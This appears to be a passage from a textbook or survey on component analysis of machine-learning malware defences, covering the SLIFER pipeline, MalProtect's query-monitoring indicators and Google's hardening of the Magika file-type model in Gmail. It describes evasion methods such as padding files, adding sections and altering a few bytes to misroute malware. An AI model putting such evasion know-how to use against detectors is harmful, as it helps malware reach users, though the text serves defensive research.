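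The results of removing a part also depend on the attack used, and a part can look useless if the test leaves out the attack it is meant to stop. *ROPUST* (2021), an image defence, was tested by removing one part at a time. These tests identified two sources of robustness against a white-box attack, but could not link any part to the robustness against a black-box attack. Removing another part made no difference in the white-box test, but the designers consider that part essential because it stops attackers from working out the defence's hidden parameters.

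### Signatures, static models and an emulator

*SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) analyses a pipeline for detecting Windows malware in this way. The pipeline checks each file against a set of signatures, then runs two static models, and finally runs a model that classifies the program by its behaviour in an emulator, which imitates a Windows computer. It stops as soon as any module flags the file. If the emulator crashes, the pipeline treats the file as harmless.

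The attack added content from harmless programs to malware until one of the static models missed it. It produced 388 evasive programs by adding new sections and 469 by padding the end of the file. The pipeline had caught all the originals, even without the signatures or the emulator. The table shows how much of the altered malware each version caught, before and after the researchers tuned the thresholds.

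| Version | New sections | Padding | New sections, tuned | Padding, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 86% | 87% | 88% | 89% |
| Without emulator | 76% | 80% | 81% | 80% |
| Without signatures | 71% | 77% | 79% | 81% |

The emulator raised the detection rate on ordinary malware by at most about one percentage point, but removing it lowered the detection rate under attack by seven to ten points. A vendor that looked only at performance on ordinary malware might therefore have dropped the emulator.

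The signatures contributed more than Ponte and colleagues expected, partly because the sections the attacker added sometimes happened to match a signature. The signatures therefore caught 20 altered programs whose originals they had missed. This contribution may not survive an adaptive attack, because the attacker was trying to fool only a static model, and one who knew about the signatures could add different content. Added content can also help the attacker evade signatures, because some apply only to files below a certain size.

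Which part looks more valuable also depends on how the researchers count crashes. If a crash counts as a detection, the full pipeline catches 93% of the malware with new sections before tuning. Removing the emulator lowers this to 76%, while removing the signatures lowers it only to 89%, which makes the emulator much more important. But the pipeline would also flag 26% of harmless files in one collection and 38% in the other, so Ponte and colleagues had good reason to count crashes as harmless.

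The false-positive rates also differed. Before tuning, the full pipeline wrongly flagged 6.4% of harmless files in the collection that supplied the attacked malware, compared with 5.8% without the emulator. In a pipeline where any module can flag a file, adding a module can never reduce detection, even if the module flags files at random. A fair test would lower the thresholds of the version without the emulator until its false-positive rate also reached 6.4%, which might remove some of the emulator's apparent contribution.

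### MalProtect's six indicators

MalProtect, Rashid and Such's system for monitoring query histories, has more parts whose effects need to be separated. It stores the latest 10,000 queries from all users together, so an attacker can't evade it by spreading queries across several accounts. For each new query, it calculates six scores, called threat indicators.

| Indicator | What it measures | Comparison |
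|---|---|---|
| 1 | Difference from the most similar earlier query | Average difference between training programs |
| 2 | Most features shared with any earlier query | Average number shared by training programs |
| 3A | Number of features present | Average for training programs |
| 3B | Number of features present | Usual range in recent queries |
| 4A | Autoencoder error | Highest error on the training programs |
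| 4B | Autoencoder error | Usual range in recent queries |

Suppose training programs differ from one another by 50 features on average, and a new query differs from an earlier one by only five. The first indicator's score is (50 − 5) ÷ 50 = 0.9, which suggests that someone is making small changes to one program. An attacker can lower this score by adding many unused features at once, but must keep the features that support the malicious behaviour. The second indicator looks for these shared features.

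An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs vectors well when they resemble its training data and badly when they are unusual, so a large reconstruction error can indicate tampering.

A decision model combines the six scores to predict whether an attack is in progress. Rashid and Such trained it on more than 1,000 simulated examples to set the weight of each indicator. If it predicts an attack, MalProtect returns "malware" without passing the query to the detector.

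The MalProtect paper tested six malware detectors without monitoring, with MalProtect, and with three earlier monitoring methods. Two of the earlier methods, the L₀ defence and Stateful Detection, look for similar queries, while PRADA checks whether the differences between queries follow a normal distribution. The table gives average evasion rates for an attacker who has the detector's training data. The first column uses the highest average reached as the attacker made more queries, and the last uses the better version of MalProtect.

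| Data | No monitoring | L₀ | PRADA | Stateful Detection | MalProtect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo (Android) | 84% | 57.5% | 46.9% | 37.5% | 13% |
| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 94% | 43.8% | 19.3% | 50.3% | 5% |
| Drebin (Android) | 91% | 71.3% | 62% | 69.9% | 6% |

Monitoring clearly contributed a lot in this test, though the attacks used about 230 malicious programs from each collection and altered only their feature vectors. PRADA's result on the Windows data looks better than it is because PRADA wrongly flagged many harmless queries. MalProtect's false-positive rate stayed close to that of the unmonitored detector.

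Rashid and Such also compared two decision models, a logistic regression and a neural network. The two performed about equally well, so MalProtect's success doesn't seem to depend on a complicated way of combining the scores.

The indicators were compared using SHAP, which uses the Shapley value to estimate how much each input influences a model's output. Indicator 4A, which compares the autoencoder error with the training data, had the greatest influence for both decision models on all three datasets. The indicators based on similarity had less influence, although two of the earlier defences rely entirely on similarity.

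These rankings are weaker evidence than a removal test, because SHAP measures how much the decision model uses an indicator rather than how many more attacks would succeed without it. Indicator 4B uses the same autoencoder error as 4A, so a retrained decision model might perform almost as well without 4A. Testing a version with only 4A would be just as informative, because it would show whether MalProtect beats the earlier defences by combining six indicators or mainly through one particularly good indicator.

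The adaptive attack doesn't settle this either. The attacker knew that 4A mattered most, but responded only by adding fewer features at a time and removing others. Evasion rose only slightly and sometimes fell, probably because the attack removed harmless features that it needed to fool the detector. A stronger attack would search directly for changes that keep the autoencoder's error low.

### One learned component in Gmail's pipeline

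The parts of a deployed system can affect one another in ways that a test of a single model would miss. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studies Magika, a neural network that identifies file types for Gmail. Magika helps to send each attachment to a suitable scanner, such as one for PDF documents, but doesn't decide whether the attachment is malicious. Running every scanner on every file would be too slow and expensive.

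Magika improves the system on ordinary files. Google reports that it identifies file types 12% better than the earlier rules, which lets specialised scanners check 11% more files. But it also gave attackers another way to avoid detection, without having to fool the right scanner. If they could make Magika misidentify the malware's file type, the malware would go to a scanner that wasn't designed to detect it.

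Nasr and colleagues had full knowledge of the model, Magika, because Gmail was using the same version that Google had released publicly. They altered files in seven common formats, changing only bytes that did not affect how the files worked. With 13 changed bytes, they made Magika misidentify 90% of the files. So few changes were enough partly because Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, whatever its size.

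The 90% is the rate at which Magika made mistakes, not the rate at which malware got through Gmail. Other rules also affect where a file goes, and the researchers had to get past those. With Google's permission, they sent one altered malicious PDF to their own account, and Gmail delivered it. This proves that an error in Magika could contribute to a failure of the whole pipeline, but one file isn't enough to estimate how often that would happen.

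The researchers then tested several changes separately to find a way to harden Magika. The deployed model would be private, so attackers would have to rely on transfer attacks from substitute models.

| Change to the private model | Result under attack | Effect on ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from a different random start | 35% success with ten changed bytes and one substitute; much higher with more substitutes | Little or none |
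| Read different parts of the file | Over 90% success with enough substitutes | Little or none |
| Adversarial training | Resisted changes up to the size used in training, then failed almost completely | Fell from 99% to 97% when trained on ten-byte changes, and below 90% for 15 |
| Scramble the input with a secret key | 20% success with 50 changed bytes | Small loss with one round of scrambling, larger with more |

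The last method applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each 16-byte block before the model reads it. Changing one byte then alters several bytes of the model's input, and attackers can't predict how without the key. The researchers attacked the defence using 512 substitute models trained with other keys and still had limited success. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google now uses it in Gmail.

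The drop in attack success from 90% with 13 bytes to 20% with 50 therefore reflects both Google's scrambling of the input and the attackers' loss of access to the deployed model. The first row of the table shows the effect of a private model without scrambling. Keeping the model private stopped many attacks based on one substitute model, but far fewer when the attacker trained more substitutes. Against a well-resourced attacker, most of the improvement probably came from the scrambling.

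This defence is proactive because Nasr and colleagues built it in response to their own simulated attack. Attackers who obtained the private model and key could still evade it, and those who could query the real model directly would do better than those who relied on substitutes. The study doesn't measure how much more malware the whole pipeline catches with the hardened version of Magika.

### Crediting hardening, monitoring and updates

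When a proposed defence combines hardening with monitoring or updates, only component analysis can show which measure produced the gain. For two measures, researchers need to test the system with neither, with each one alone, and with both.

The MalProtect study has only some of these. All six detectors already used a defence, such as adversarial training or voting among several models. They were easy to evade without monitoring and much harder to evade with it, so monitoring accounted for most of the improvement. But Rashid and Such did not test MalProtect with an undefended detector, so it isn't clear whether the other defences still contributed anything.

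A vendor needs to know which measure produces the gain because some measures don't work everywhere the product runs. Monitoring needs a record of the attacker's queries, which the vendor may not have if the detector runs on customers' own devices, but a hardened model still works there. If monitoring accounted for nearly all of the gain, the same product could be well protected on a server and almost unprotected on a laptop.

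Researchers also have to measure more than one kind of gain, or they may dismiss a useful part of a defence. In McFadden and colleagues' three-year test, monthly updates improved ordinary detection but added almost no resistance to attack, while hardening did the reverse.

A label such as "hardening" can also cover several parts of a defence, as the five variants in the drift-adaptive study show. In PAD, the paired detectors needed adversarial training. Without it, the same design stopped almost none of the altered malware, even when the attacker ignored the second detector.

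The same method can separate the proactive and reactive parts of a single update, such as when a vendor retrains a detector on one captured program and 1,000 simulated variations of it. The vendor can train a second detector on the captured program alone, then test both on variations that neither was trained on. The simulated variations were useful if the first detector catches many more of these at the same false-positive rate, but if the two catch about the same number, most of the benefit came from the captured program.
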